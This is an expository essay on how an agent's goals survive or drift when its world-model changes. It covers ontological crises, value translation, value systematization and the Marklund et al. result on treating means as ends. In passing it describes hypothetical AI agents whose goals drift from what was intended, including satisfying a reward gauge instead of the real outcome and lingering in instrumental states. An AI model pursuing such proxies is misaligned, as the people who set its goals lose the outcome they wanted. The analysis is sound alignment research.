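Awareness growth happens when an agent comes to consider possibilities or distinctions that its model had left out. In ordinary learning, the agent finds out which of the possibilities it already had in mind is true. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), the philosopher Richard Bradley modeled awareness growth with two operations. Expansion adds a possibility that the old model didn't contain, and refinement divides an old possibility into finer ones. An agent that thought its gear could only turn forward or stand still expands its model when it learns that the gear can run backward. It refines its model when it learns that a gear can turn either smoothly or while slipping a little on its shaft.

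The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, worked out how an agent's preferences might change as its model expands. In their framework, a state specifies the consequence of every available action. If the agent can oil the gear or leave it alone, and the gear can turn or stand still after either action, there are 2² = 4 states. Once the agent learns that the gear can also run backward, each action has three possible consequences, and there are 3² = 9 states.

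Their rule for beliefs, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old states. For example, if these probabilities were 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the agent gives the five new states a total of 0.2, the old ones drop to 0.4, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states get in total. Ordinary Bayesian updating instead removes states and scales up the rest in proportion.

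The new utility function likewise agrees with the old one on every old consequence and every gamble among them. If the agent used to value half speed as much as a 40% chance of full speed, it still does after learning that gears can run backward. But the old utilities don't determine the utility of running backward, which could be −5 or 5.

The first half of this result is what Ruthenis would want, but Karni and Vierø assume it rather than derive it from the ordinary requirements of rationality. They call this axiom invariant risk preferences. An agent whose ranking of the old consequences changed would violate the axiom but could still obey expected utility theory before and after the discovery.

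Some discoveries reveal a connection that the agent had thought impossible, without adding any new consequences. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, not knowing that the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever. In Karni and Vierø's model, learning this changes the doctors' beliefs but not their utilities. Finding the pipe from the pump to the gear was a discovery of the same kind.

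Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, object to reverse Bayesianism even as a rule for beliefs, because becoming aware of something can itself be evidence. If you think you understand a situation completely and see someone act strangely in it, you may conclude that the person is irrational. If you then discover a fact you had never thought of, you should think it more likely that the person had good reasons, because you now know your understanding was incomplete.

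*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) proposes a more flexible rule. In its example, a patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A doctor then explains that C comes in two variants and that the tests have ruled out one of them. A should stay twice as likely as B, while C should become less likely relative to both. How much less depends on how the patient would have divided C's 1/4 between the variants, which the rule does not specify. An even division gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. When the evidence has nothing to do with the possibilities that someone had in mind, which Piermont calls a paradigm shift, the rule allows almost any new probabilities.

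The patient can at least look up how common each variant is, but an agent that wonders how much it wants a gear to run backward can find out only by reflection, and only if it already had an attitude to discover.

An agent can prepare for surprises in general. Under Augustus De Morgan's 1838 rule, the probability that the next observation will be of an entirely new kind is 1/(T + 1) after T observations. An agent that has inspected nine gears therefore gives the tenth a one-in-ten chance of doing something the agent has never seen. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) shows which preferences correspond to this rule. Karni and Vierø (2016) also assign a utility to consequences that the agent can't yet imagine, but this utility is for unknown consequences in general. When a particular surprise arrives, the agent still has to decide how much it wants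 it.

### A gear that slips

Slippage raises a different difficulty from running backward, because the agent already had a utility for turning, and a slipping gear that completes one turn a minute is turning. Karni and Vierø's first theorem doesn't cover a consequence that splits, and neither does their second. The second involves refinement, but it applies when the agent discovers a new action. Each old state then splits according to what the new action would lead to, while the consequences stay whole.

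The agent could treat smooth turning as the old consequence and slippage as a new one. Smooth turning would then keep its utility of 1, and slippage could have any utility. The agent could also treat both as the old consequence, which would give both a utility of 1. The axioms don't determine which of the finer descriptions gets the old one's utility.

London and Mohseni extend refinement to agents that are unsure what utilities they will end up with. Their main constraint is the refinement reflection principle, which requires an agent's present utility for an option to equal the utility it expects to give that option after dividing it. Let q be the probability that the gear turns smoothly, given that it turns, and let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities that the agent will assign to smooth turning and slippage. Since turning is worth 1 now,

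1 = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂]

where E is the average over all the ways the refinement might come out. With q = 0.8, here are three of them:

| Attitude after refinement | Smooth turning | Slippage | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to slippage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dislikes slippage | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Likes slippage | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 |

An agent obeys the principle whether it is certain of any one row or undecided between them. The principle only excludes an agent that expects a closer look to make turning better or worse overall. Unlike strict reverse Bayesianism, London and Mohseni also let the probability of turning change when the agent refines it, as long as the agent doesn't expect that probability to rise or fall.

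The principle is designed to agree with two that the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson proposed in 2021. The first is that an agent's probabilities should match those it expects to have once its awareness has grown. The second is that a rational agent shouldn't expect its preference rankings to change. An agent violates the second if it is about to study machines and foresees that it will end up preferring a working piston to a turning gear. But an agent that ends up with this preference unexpectedly doesn't, so the principle restricts what agents may predict about their goals but allows the goals to change.

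London and Mohseni also prove that an agent benefits on average from refining its best option, if it thinks the finer options might differ in value. Suppose the agent can drive the gear with a toothed wheel, which runs smoothly, or with a belt, which slips. Until now it has thought of both as "driving the gear", and it would have ended up with the toothed wheel 80% of the time. It thinks reflection is equally likely to leave it disliking slippage or liking it, with the utilities in the table. Without reflection, it expects a utility of 1. If it reflects, it will choose the toothed wheel and get 1.1 if it comes to dislike slippage, or choose the belt and get 1.4 if it comes to like it, for an average of 1.25.

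This gives the agent a reason to fill the gap in its goal if the thinking lowers its utility by less than 0.25. It gives no reason to fill the gap in one way rather than another. The calculation also assumes that the agent should go by the utilities it will have after reflection. London and Mohseni intend the model for agents spelling out commitments they already endorse. If reflection about slippage worked more like a drug, the agent could expect to be happy with the belt afterward and still have no reason now to want that.

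### De Blanc's method for an ontological crisis

Expansion and refinement both leave the agent with its old possibilities, or with pieces of them. In an ontological crisis, the agent may lose the terms that define its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It learned classical physics, so it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then switches to a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms at all.

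Pärnpuu (2016) argues in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that this is several problems rather than one. He separates changes in granularity, where a model describes the same thing in more or less detail, from changes in context, where the level of detail stays the same but the surroundings are different. The agent that wants a steady temperature faces a change in granularity. An agent that learns what its gear does in the machine mainly faces a change in context, which can be easier to handle because its new model still contains the gear.

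De Blanc's solution is to translate new states into old ones. Let φ be a rule that takes a state s of the new model and gives a probability to each state t of the old one. The agent then composes φ with its old utility function:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

For example, if φ maps a slipping gear to "turning" with probability 0.7 and to "standing still" with probability 0.3, a slipping gear gets a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

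The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. A matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A contains the probabilities of the readings in each state. The agent has the same actions and sensors in both models.

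A good translation should let each model simulate the other. The agent starts with a state in the new model, uses φ to translate it into old states, predicts the effect of an action with the old model, and translates the result back with a second rule. De Blanc calls this rule φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. The translated result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should be true when the agent starts from the old model, and the translated states should also lead to the right sensor readings.

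De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the true probability distribution and q an approximation to it, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it becomes large when the approximation gives very little probability to something that happens often. If a coin is fair and the approximation gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize

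Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where each D adds up the divergences of a matrix's columns. (De Blanc's own formula has a translation on both sides of A₀ and A₁, which can't be right because the matrices have the wrong sizes for it, but his explanation in words implies the terms given here.)

#### The corridor

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it steps into an end wall. It can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

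A computer program started from random values for φ and φ⁻¹ and improved them bit by bit. It found several solutions that no small change could improve, and the best of ten runs produced this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
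| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column translates one new cell into old cells. The new end cells correspond to the old ends, and the new middle cell is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the ends. Suppose it had wanted to stand in old cell 3 instead. That cell was one step from the right end and two steps from the left, and the agent may never have considered which of these it cared about. In the new corridor, cell 4 is one step from the right end and cell 3 is two steps from the left. De Blanc's matrix gives cell 4 a utility of 1 and cell 3 a utility of 0.496, so the agent goes to cell 4. φ is chosen only by how well the two models predict each other, regardless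 of what the agent wanted.

The same is true of the slipping gear. If the agent's gauge shows "turning" 70% of the time when the gear slips, and the old model treats the gauge as perfectly reliable, then the term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) is smallest when slippage is mapped to "turning" with probability 0.7, so slippage would be worth about 0.7. If the gauge showed "turning" only half the time, slippage would be worth about 0.5, even though the gear would be slipping in the same way.

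De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones. It applies only to models of this type, and it takes too much computation for large ones. He left open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, and when states vary continuously. He said that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. In his figures, this holds for the ends of the corridor, but the new middle cell comes back as itself only 27.6% of the time and as one of its neighbors 71.5% of the time.

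### Concepts that carry over

An agent would have less to worry about if it knew in advance that a concept would reappear in later models. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee that it will. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed itself. For example, the latent could be the gear's rotation, and the observations could be the movements of two of its teeth, one on the left and one on the right.

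The redundancy condition is that each observation alone determines the latent. The gear's rotation meets it because watching any one tooth is enough to tell how the gear is rotating. The mediation condition is that the observations are independent of each other once the latent is known. Someone who knows the rotation learns nothing more about the right tooth by watching the left one, if the teeth's remaining small vibrations are unrelated. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

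Suppose the agent adopts a new model with different latents, perhaps the positions of all the atoms. The theorem assumes that the new model makes the same predictions about the two teeth and that its latents also satisfy mediation. The new latents then determine the gear's rotation. The idea of the proof is that each tooth contains the full information about the rotation, and any information the teeth share must pass through the new latents, because the teeth are independent given those latents.

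Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. The new model might use either the left tooth's movement or the right tooth's as its latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. A concept is therefore certain to survive translation only if it can be recovered from either tooth alone.

This makes it easier for an agent to keep a goal about rotation. If z is the new model's description of the gear, a function f gives the rate r = f(z), and the agent can set U(z) = u(f(z)). It doesn't have to divide a new state between several old ones, as φ did with the middle of the corridor.

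Real teeth bend and wear, so the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the old latent, and the new latents fall short of mediation by at most δ bits, then the new latents leave at most δ + 2ε bits of uncertainty about the old one.

In their example, a woman tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails was more common), and does the same with another 1,000 tosses. She can almost always infer the first batch's median from the second batch, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Given the bias, the tosses are exactly independent, so δ = 0. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair.

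Temperature is another of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, every region big enough to measure has nearly the same temperature, and the regions are otherwise almost independent. This suggests a solution for de Blanc's agent, which had defined temperature by the movement of atoms and then adopted a model without atoms. If it had defined temperature as what the regions of the gas have in common, any quantum model that made the same predictions about those regions and explained how they were connected would also have had to determine the temperature.

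The guarantee applies only when a natural latent exists, and sometimes none does. Two gears joined by a loose belt may turn at similar rates without either rate determining the other, and then there may be nothing that satisfies both conditions even approximately. The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions about the observations. If the agent discovers that its gear is cracked and the halves can move separately, its predictions about the teeth change, and the guarantee no longer applies.

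Two agents can translate a concept perfectly into their new models and still value different things. For example, both may be able to find the gear's rotation, but one wants any gear that turns once a minute, while the other wants it only if it doesn't slip on the shaft. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies equally to both agents because it is about which variables a model determines. The first agent has kept the goal u(r), as the theorem ensures it can. The second has started to care about slipping as well, and the theorem doesn't prevent that change.

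### Making diamond after nuclear physics

The standard test case for these methods is an agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, which seems clear. In a hypothetical case, the agent's programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. The agent's world-model treats carbon as a basic kind of object with the code number 6, and its utility function counts objects of type 6 that are bonded to four others. When the agent learns that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons, its new model has no basic objects of type 6.

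Most people would expect the agent to conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons, and to keep making diamond. The page calls this step utility rebinding and describes finding a formula for it as an open problem.

This is difficult partly because carbon atoms differ. Most have six neutrons, but carbon-14 atoms have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same kinds of bonds, so it could make a diamond. *Diamond maximizer*, a related description of the problem, counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, regardless of how many neutrons it has. An agent whose goal was set before it knew about neutrons has no such rule. If someone offers it either a small ordinary diamond or a larger one made of carbon-14, its old goal doesn't determine which to take.

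The refinement reflection principle constrains averages, so it barely limits how the agent values a rare case, even one the agent could later make common. For example, only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14. If the agent valued each carbon-14 atom at −1,000 and every other carbon atom at 1, the average would fall by about a billionth, and a tiny increase in the value of the others would make up for it.

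De Blanc's method would probably translate carbon-14 as carbon if the agent could only observe chemical reactions. If the agent also had a Geiger counter, carbon-14 would set it off, as radium does but ordinary carbon doesn't. Chemists knew about radium before they knew about nuclei, so the best translation might be partly carbon and partly radium, and the agent would then value a carbon-14 diamond at some fraction of an ordinary one. Nobody could do this computation for a realistic model of physics.

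Natural latents do better at first. Any two chips of the same stone are equally hard and bend light in the same way, and the fact that the stone is diamond explains this. A nuclear model that makes the same predictions about the chips should therefore determine whether they are diamond. But two chips of a carbon-14 diamond are also both radioactive, and the fact that they are diamond doesn't explain this. Once the agent measures radioactivity, the natural latent becomes a finer concept, such as diamond with a particular mix of isotopes. The agent can find both concepts in its new model, but it still has to decide which to maximize.

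Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People valued whole human minds, then learned that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, some of which chimpanzees share. Even if we knew everything about a chimpanzee's brain, we would still have to decide whether an animal with some of these parts but not others counts as a "person" we care about. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions would answer a moral question, even if someone did it only to keep up with neuroscience.

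A reader objects in a comment below the page that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example. The reader argues that a realistic agent would learn its concepts rather than get them from a hand-written definition, and that whatever process taught it to recognize programmers or diamonds could also work out what those words refer to under new physics. The objection is convincing for ordinary diamonds, since an agent that learned from samples can go on recognizing stones like them. But if none of its samples contained a noticeable amount of carbon-14, they don't determine whether carbon-14 counts, so two learning processes that agree about every sample could still disagree about it.

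A realistic agent would also use a model with several levels, like the one Ruthenis described. It could keep "diamond" at the level of stones and add nuclei at a lower level. Discovering nuclei would then be less disruptive, but the model could still change in other ways. Arbital's page suggests that an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, so it might need to rebind its goal even if it had learned nothing new about what diamonds are.

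### Evaluating outcomes in the original ontology

One proposal for avoiding these problems is to keep the agent's values defined in its original ontology. The agent may build any model it needs to make predictions, but it assigns utilities only in the terms it started with.

Things go badly wrong if the agent's beliefs stay in the original ontology along with its goal. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of its observations. Arbital's page describes a variant, AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, this agent can't take the results at face value. Its simplest available explanation is that its universe contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what its camera shows. It therefore tries to make diamond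 in the universe outside the computer. Diamonds in our universe don't count, because for this agent they aren't made of real carbon.

Anchoring only the values is more promising. The agent accepts nuclear physics, uses it to predict the outcome of an action, and converts the prediction into a picture of classical atoms, where it counts the diamonds. The utility function doesn't change, but the conversion is de Blanc's φ again, so someone still has to specify which collections of protons, neutrons and electrons count as objects of type 6, including whether carbon-14 does.

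With a gear, the translation is trivial, because the new model still contains the gear and its rate. The rule U(x, y) = u(x) is a case of anchoring, since it depends only on what was in the original ontology. Under this rule, the agent can never come to care about a distinction it didn't start with. It will always be indifferent between the toothed wheel and the belt, and will miss the gain of 0.25 that, by London and Mohseni's theorem, an agent would get by thinking about slippage first. Ruthenis could reply that the agent misses nothing, because the two drives are equally good by its current utilities.

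Anchoring can also leave an agent with no preferences, because all outcomes have the same utility if none of them in the new model translates into anything the agent valued. Arbital's page suggests that something like this happens to people who feel that there is no room for love in a universe made only of atoms. Their desires respond to the mind's built-in way of representing other people, and a description of atoms doesn't activate that representation.

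The most extreme version of the proposal anchors the goal to the agent's sensory input. De Blanc points out that the set of possible inputs stays the same when the rest of the ontology changes, so a goal about inputs never needs translating. AIXI in its original form has such a goal, because it maximizes a reward signal. De Blanc rejected this solution because we care about what an agent does to the world, and a signal is only a proxy for that. An agent that wanted its gauge to show one turn a minute could keep that goal through any discovery about gears, pistons or atoms, but a gauge stuck at one would satisfy the goal just as well.

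## Simplicity, translation between levels and forgotten purposes

An agent can have a goal about its gear that carries over perfectly into its new model and still end up caring about the machine instead. Ngo and Ruthenis each described a way this can happen. In Ngo's, the agent replaces its old goal with a simpler one, so premise 4 fails because the agent's preference for simplicity has overridden the goal. In Ruthenis's, the agent notices that the gear usually turns when the machine is running, aims for a running machine as a shortcut, and eventually forgets that it was a shortcut, so premise 5 fails. A better memory would protect the original goal in Ruthenis's case but not in Ngo's.

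### Systematization and concretization

*Value systematization* describes how values can become special cases of broader ones. Besides utilitarianism, Ngo's examples include a child's desire to win games, which grows into a desire for large-scale achievement, and separate worries about harm to nature, which grow into an identity as an environmentalist. How far this goes depends on the balance between what Ngo calls the "meta-values" of simplicity and conservatism.

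Simplicity is hard to define here. One commenter doubted that anyone would call general relativity simpler than Newton's mechanics. Ngo answered that it is simpler than Newton's mechanics plus ad hoc adjustments for Mercury's orbit. He added that agents may really be looking for something like "well-foundedness", the ability to derive everything from a few premises. A simple value can also require a complex agent. "Maximize welfare" is a short instruction, but an agent that follows it may need a much more detailed world-model than one that follows ten rules. Ngo acknowledges this problem and thinks solving it will take a more sophisticated notion of simplicity.

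The opposite process is value concretization, in which values become more specific. Ngo imagines an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources and is then trained further in an environment where money is the only resource. Wanting money earns just as much reward there as wanting resources, and if wanting money is also simpler, the broader value may disappear. A goal about a gear could arise in the same way. An agent that wanted all machines to run well might end up wanting one gear to turn if it trained in a workshop where that gear was the only thing that ever went wrong.

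Ngo thinks the two processes can work together. If an agent systematizes all but one of its values, the last one accounts for a large share of the remaining complexity, and the agent could become much simpler by dropping it. Suppose ten values have a complexity of 1 each, and nine of them merge into one value with a complexity of 2. The tenth value's share of the total rises from a tenth to a third, but dropping it still reduces the total by only 1, so an agent that minimizes total complexity has no more reason to drop it than before. Ngo's suggestion works better if the ten values had something in common. For example, ten goals about ten gears might all rely on one method of counting turns. Once nine of them have merged into a goal about the machine, the agent needs that method for only one gear, so dropping the last goal would let it drop the method too.

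Ngo's two claims about which agents will systematize depend on different motives. The first depends on the agent liking simplicity, and the second on it wanting well-defined preferences. An agent could have either motive without the other.

### How much an agent must like simplicity

Ruthenis's objection to the first claim was that the simplest values are no values at all. The agent in the earlier example minimizes the complexity of its values plus k times their distance from its present ones, so a higher k makes it more conservative. Its present values had a complexity of 5, and the simpler values had a complexity of 2 and a distance of 4. Having no values has a complexity of 0 and an assumed distance of 10.

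| k | Keep present values | Adopt the simpler values | Have no values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.8 | 2 |

This agent systematizes only if k is between 1/3 and 3/4. If k is higher, the agent keeps its old values, and if k is lower, it stops wanting anything. The exact limits depend on invented numbers, but any sufficiently conservative agent will keep its old values, and any agent that cares about almost nothing except simplicity will prefer to have no values. So Ngo's first claim requires agents to value simplicity enough to systematize their values, but not so much that they discard them.

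Wanting well-defined preferences doesn't rule out having no values either, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has a definite attitude to every situation it could face. Only conservatism makes having no values unattractive.

Ruthenis also argued that a preference for simplicity has to be stronger to move the old values further. He once thought training could produce a strong enough preference. Suppose training rewards a system for some objective. At first the system has only habits, each of which serves the objective only in some contexts. When the system begins to reason about goals, training can't simply make the objective its goal, because the system's world-model may not contain that concept, just as Stone Age humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Training can instead give the system a drive to work out what its habits, taken together, were for, and to put that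 purpose ahead of the habits. A system that had learned to oil a gear, guard it and listen for grinding might conclude that its purpose was to keep the machine running.

Ruthenis still found this story plausible, though convoluted, and gave it up because translation between levels seemed to explain the same changes without that drive. If the story is true, it supports Ngo, but it predicts systematization only in agents whose training gave them the drive. An agent whose goal about the gear came from somewhere else might not have the drive.

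### Conflicts, exceptions and gut feelings

Ngo's second claim applies to agents whose values leave some cases undecided. Ruthenis thought that when two values conflict, adding up their utilities already decides the case. Ngo replied that this only hides the undecided part inside free parameters.

This reply succeeds if the agent is a program that stores a number for each value, because it then has an answer to every conflict, even if nobody who watched it could have predicted that answer. Its numbers may be arbitrary, but so is wanting a gear to turn once a minute, and an agent has no reason to give up a preference just because it is arbitrary. If the agent never had such numbers, it has no utilities to add until it chooses them, and Ngo is right that adding utilities doesn't solve the problem.

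Ngo remarked that highly capable minds would probably have ways to notice and correct parts of their thinking that "don't make sense". Wei Dai, the commenter who had asked why unclear cases should be a problem at all, also asked what that phrase meant.

One way an agent's values can fail to make sense is that its choices undo each other. Suppose the agent wants its gear to turn and also likes quiet. On Monday the gear feels more important, so it pays a mechanic $10 to start the machine. On Tuesday quiet feels more important, so it pays $10 to stop it. If it keeps switching every day, it spends $70 a week and gets less of each thing than the money could have bought. Both values then give it a reason to settle the conflict, but any fixed rule would settle it. "Run the gear on weekdays" would cut the cost to $20 a week without replacing either value with something simpler.

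Another commenter suggested that people resolve conflicts between rules by adding exceptions, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y", and compared this with the player Josh Waitzkin's description of learning chess. Beginners learn a value for each piece. Later they learn that rooks work better with bishops than with knights, while queens often work better with knights, and that the original values are only rough guides. Players get better as their principles get more complicated. Someone replied that chess players all want to win, so they can test each exception by whether it helps them do so. For a conflict between a gear and quiet, the only test may be how the agent feels about the result, though the first commenter thought such feedback could shape rules just as well.

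Each exception makes an agent's values more complex, which matters if the agent likes simplicity. The agent with k = 1 kept its values because their total was 5, while the simpler values had a total of 6. Suppose that each exception adds 0.3 to the complexity of its values, and that the simpler values would have covered the same cases without exceptions. After four exceptions, the old values have a total of 6.2, and the agent switches. The motives in Ngo's two claims can therefore together produce a change that neither would have produced alone. But an agent that doesn't like simplicity can keep adding exceptions indefinitely, as a chess master does.

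### Moral simplification

Wei Dai had written before about what looks like the same phenomenon under the name "moral simplification", meaning people's tendency to accept moral theories that don't fit all of their existing values. In the comments on *Value systematization*, Wei Dai suggested four possible causes:

- People want to reason explicitly about their values, so they have to put them into words, and human reasoning can handle only fairly simple statements.
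- Moral philosophers compete for status, and others judge their theories partly by how simple they are and how many intuitions they match.
- People show each other that they have locally approved values, which is easier when the values are clear and not too complicated.
- People's liking for simple theories works well for beliefs, and they instinctively apply it to values, where it may not make sense.

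The causes that involve status and display need an audience, so they wouldn't affect an agent alone with its machine. A preference for simple theories could affect the agent, since it probably needs that preference to study machines. Wei Dai was unsure how any of the causes applied to AI.

An earlier idea of Wei Dai's makes the last cause more specific. When most of our intuitions fit a pattern, we tend to treat the few that don't as errors and replace them with whatever the pattern implies. This works well for judging the sizes of shapes. Most of our guesses agree with the mathematical idea of area, and the ones that don't are wrong, because there is a fact about which of two shapes has the larger area. There may be no such fact about what an agent should want. If an agent wants nine gears to turn once a minute and the tenth to turn twice a minute, its goal for the tenth gear breaks the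 pattern, but that doesn't make the goal a mistake.

Putting values into words is a special case, because a summary of someone's values can be useful without replacing them. One commenter on Ngo's post compared such a summary to a map. Someone who writes down a simple rule as their values has described them wrongly, and will probably feel bad if they follow the rule where it conflicts with what they really care about. A reply under *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*, a proposal to measure such changes in AI systems, suggests that the summary can also change the feelings. Someone who feels bad when other people and some animals suffer might sum this up as "I don't like it when other beings feel bad". After repeating this often enough, they may start to care what happens to shrimp. A summary adopted for convenience, as in Ruthenis's account, has then produced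 a simpler and broader value, as in Ngo's.

### Translating a value to a higher level

Ruthenis's alternative starts with an agent that has no preference for simplicity but reasons at several levels of abstraction. Let t be a state at the lower level, where the agent's utility function u applies, and let s be a state at the level above. The agent translates its value upward with

u′(s) = E[u(t) | s] = Σₜ P(t | s) · u(t)

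so a higher-level state is worth the average utility of the lower-level states it could consist of, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, if the gear turns properly with probability 0.95 when the machine is running and 0.1 when it isn't, a running machine is worth 0.95 to the agent and a stopped one 0.1.

This is the same kind of average as in Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of a coarse proposition, and de Blanc's method also composes an old utility function with a set of probabilities. De Blanc's agent has given up its old model, so it has to use the translated numbers as its goal from then on, whereas Ruthenis's agent still has its lower level and can check a number against it at any time.

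Translation tends to merge values because each level has far fewer variables than the one below. An agent that likes Alice and Bob cares about two variables at the level of individuals. At the level of countries, one variable, such as their country's prosperity, may stand in for both. Ruthenis thought that an agent that kept translating its values to higher levels might have only one value left at the top, perhaps "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek word for a flourishing life.

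The merger loses information. One agent might value prosperity because it cares about Alice and Bob, and another might value it equally because it cares about Carol and Dave. Nobody could tell from the translated values alone whom either agent cared about, so an agent that kept only its translated value couldn't work out the original.

Suppose Alice and Bob each do either well (1) or badly (0), and the agent cares only about the sum. Here is how likely each result is in an ordinary period of prosperity, in a period without prosperity, and under a new policy that brings prosperity but ruins Alice.

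| | Both do well | One does well | Neither does well | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country prospers | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| The country doesn't prosper | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The country prospers under the new policy | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Without the policy, the country won't prosper. An agent that checks what it cares about compares 0.7 with 0.8 and rejects the policy. An agent that has cached "prosperity" as its goal, storing the result and no longer looking at the calculation behind it, compares 1.6 with 0.8 and accepts the policy.

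The figure of 1.6 was correct as an average over the usual ways for a country to prosper, but it's wrong for this decision because the policy produces prosperity in an unusual way. The agent should have used P(t | s, policy) instead of P(t | s). An agent can avoid this mistake only if it remembers that 1.6 was an average of something else.

### When a shortcut becomes a goal

Using a shortcut can be reasonable. Suppose one in twenty of the policies that bring prosperity would harm Alice in this way. The agent then loses 0.1 on each of those, or 0.005 per policy on average. If the time needed to check each policy were worth more than 0.005 to Alice and Bob, an agent that cared only about them would skip the check. Ngo makes a similar point about utilitarians, who usually follow stored rules because working out every action from first principles would take too long.

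So accepting the bad policy once doesn't show that an agent has forgotten about Alice. Someone could test this by telling it what the policy will do to her, so that it doesn't have to work that out itself. The agent will then change its mind if prosperity is still only a means, but not if prosperity has become its goal.

Ruthenis thought that the more often people reason at a large scale, the more they come to treat large-scale values as goals rather than means.

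The loss in the Alice example is small, but a slight confusion of means and ends can be disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give each state a reward r, which is what the state is worth in itself, and a value V, which also counts the rewards that an optimal agent can expect to follow. An agent conflates the two to a degree β if it pursues

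r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V

instead of r. (Multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference.) With β = 0 the agent has its goals right, and with β = 1 it treats a state's entire prospects as if they were worth having for their own sake.

Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches the instrumental state, which has a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay indefinitely or move on to the terminal state, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The instrumental state is a bit like servicing a machine, a nuisance that is worth doing only because the machine runs afterward.

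Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, the best the agent can do. If V is 0 in the common state, it is about 97 in the instrumental state and 99 in the terminal state. An agent with β = 0.05 gives the instrumental state a reward of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9. It expects 3.9 per step if it stays there and only about 1.0 per step if it keeps making full rounds, so it stays. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible result. With these values of M and ε, any β above about 0.02 makes the agent stay.

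Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof covers only this three-state example, and they leave a general theorem to future work. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often visit the most rewarding states but can linger in useful, unpleasant ones. They also think their definition is probably too strict to fit real cases exactly.

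The result matters for premise 5 because it shows that an agent can fail to pursue its purpose without completely forgetting it. The agent with β = 0.05 still gives the terminal state by far the highest reward and could truthfully name the right thing if asked what it wanted most, but it would spend the rest of its life servicing the machine.

An agent can also develop this confusion while learning from someone else, without forgetting anything. If Alice dislikes the taste of vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health, an assistant that learns from her choices may wrongly conclude that she likes the taste. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards from choices can produce this error.

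### Telling the two mechanisms apart

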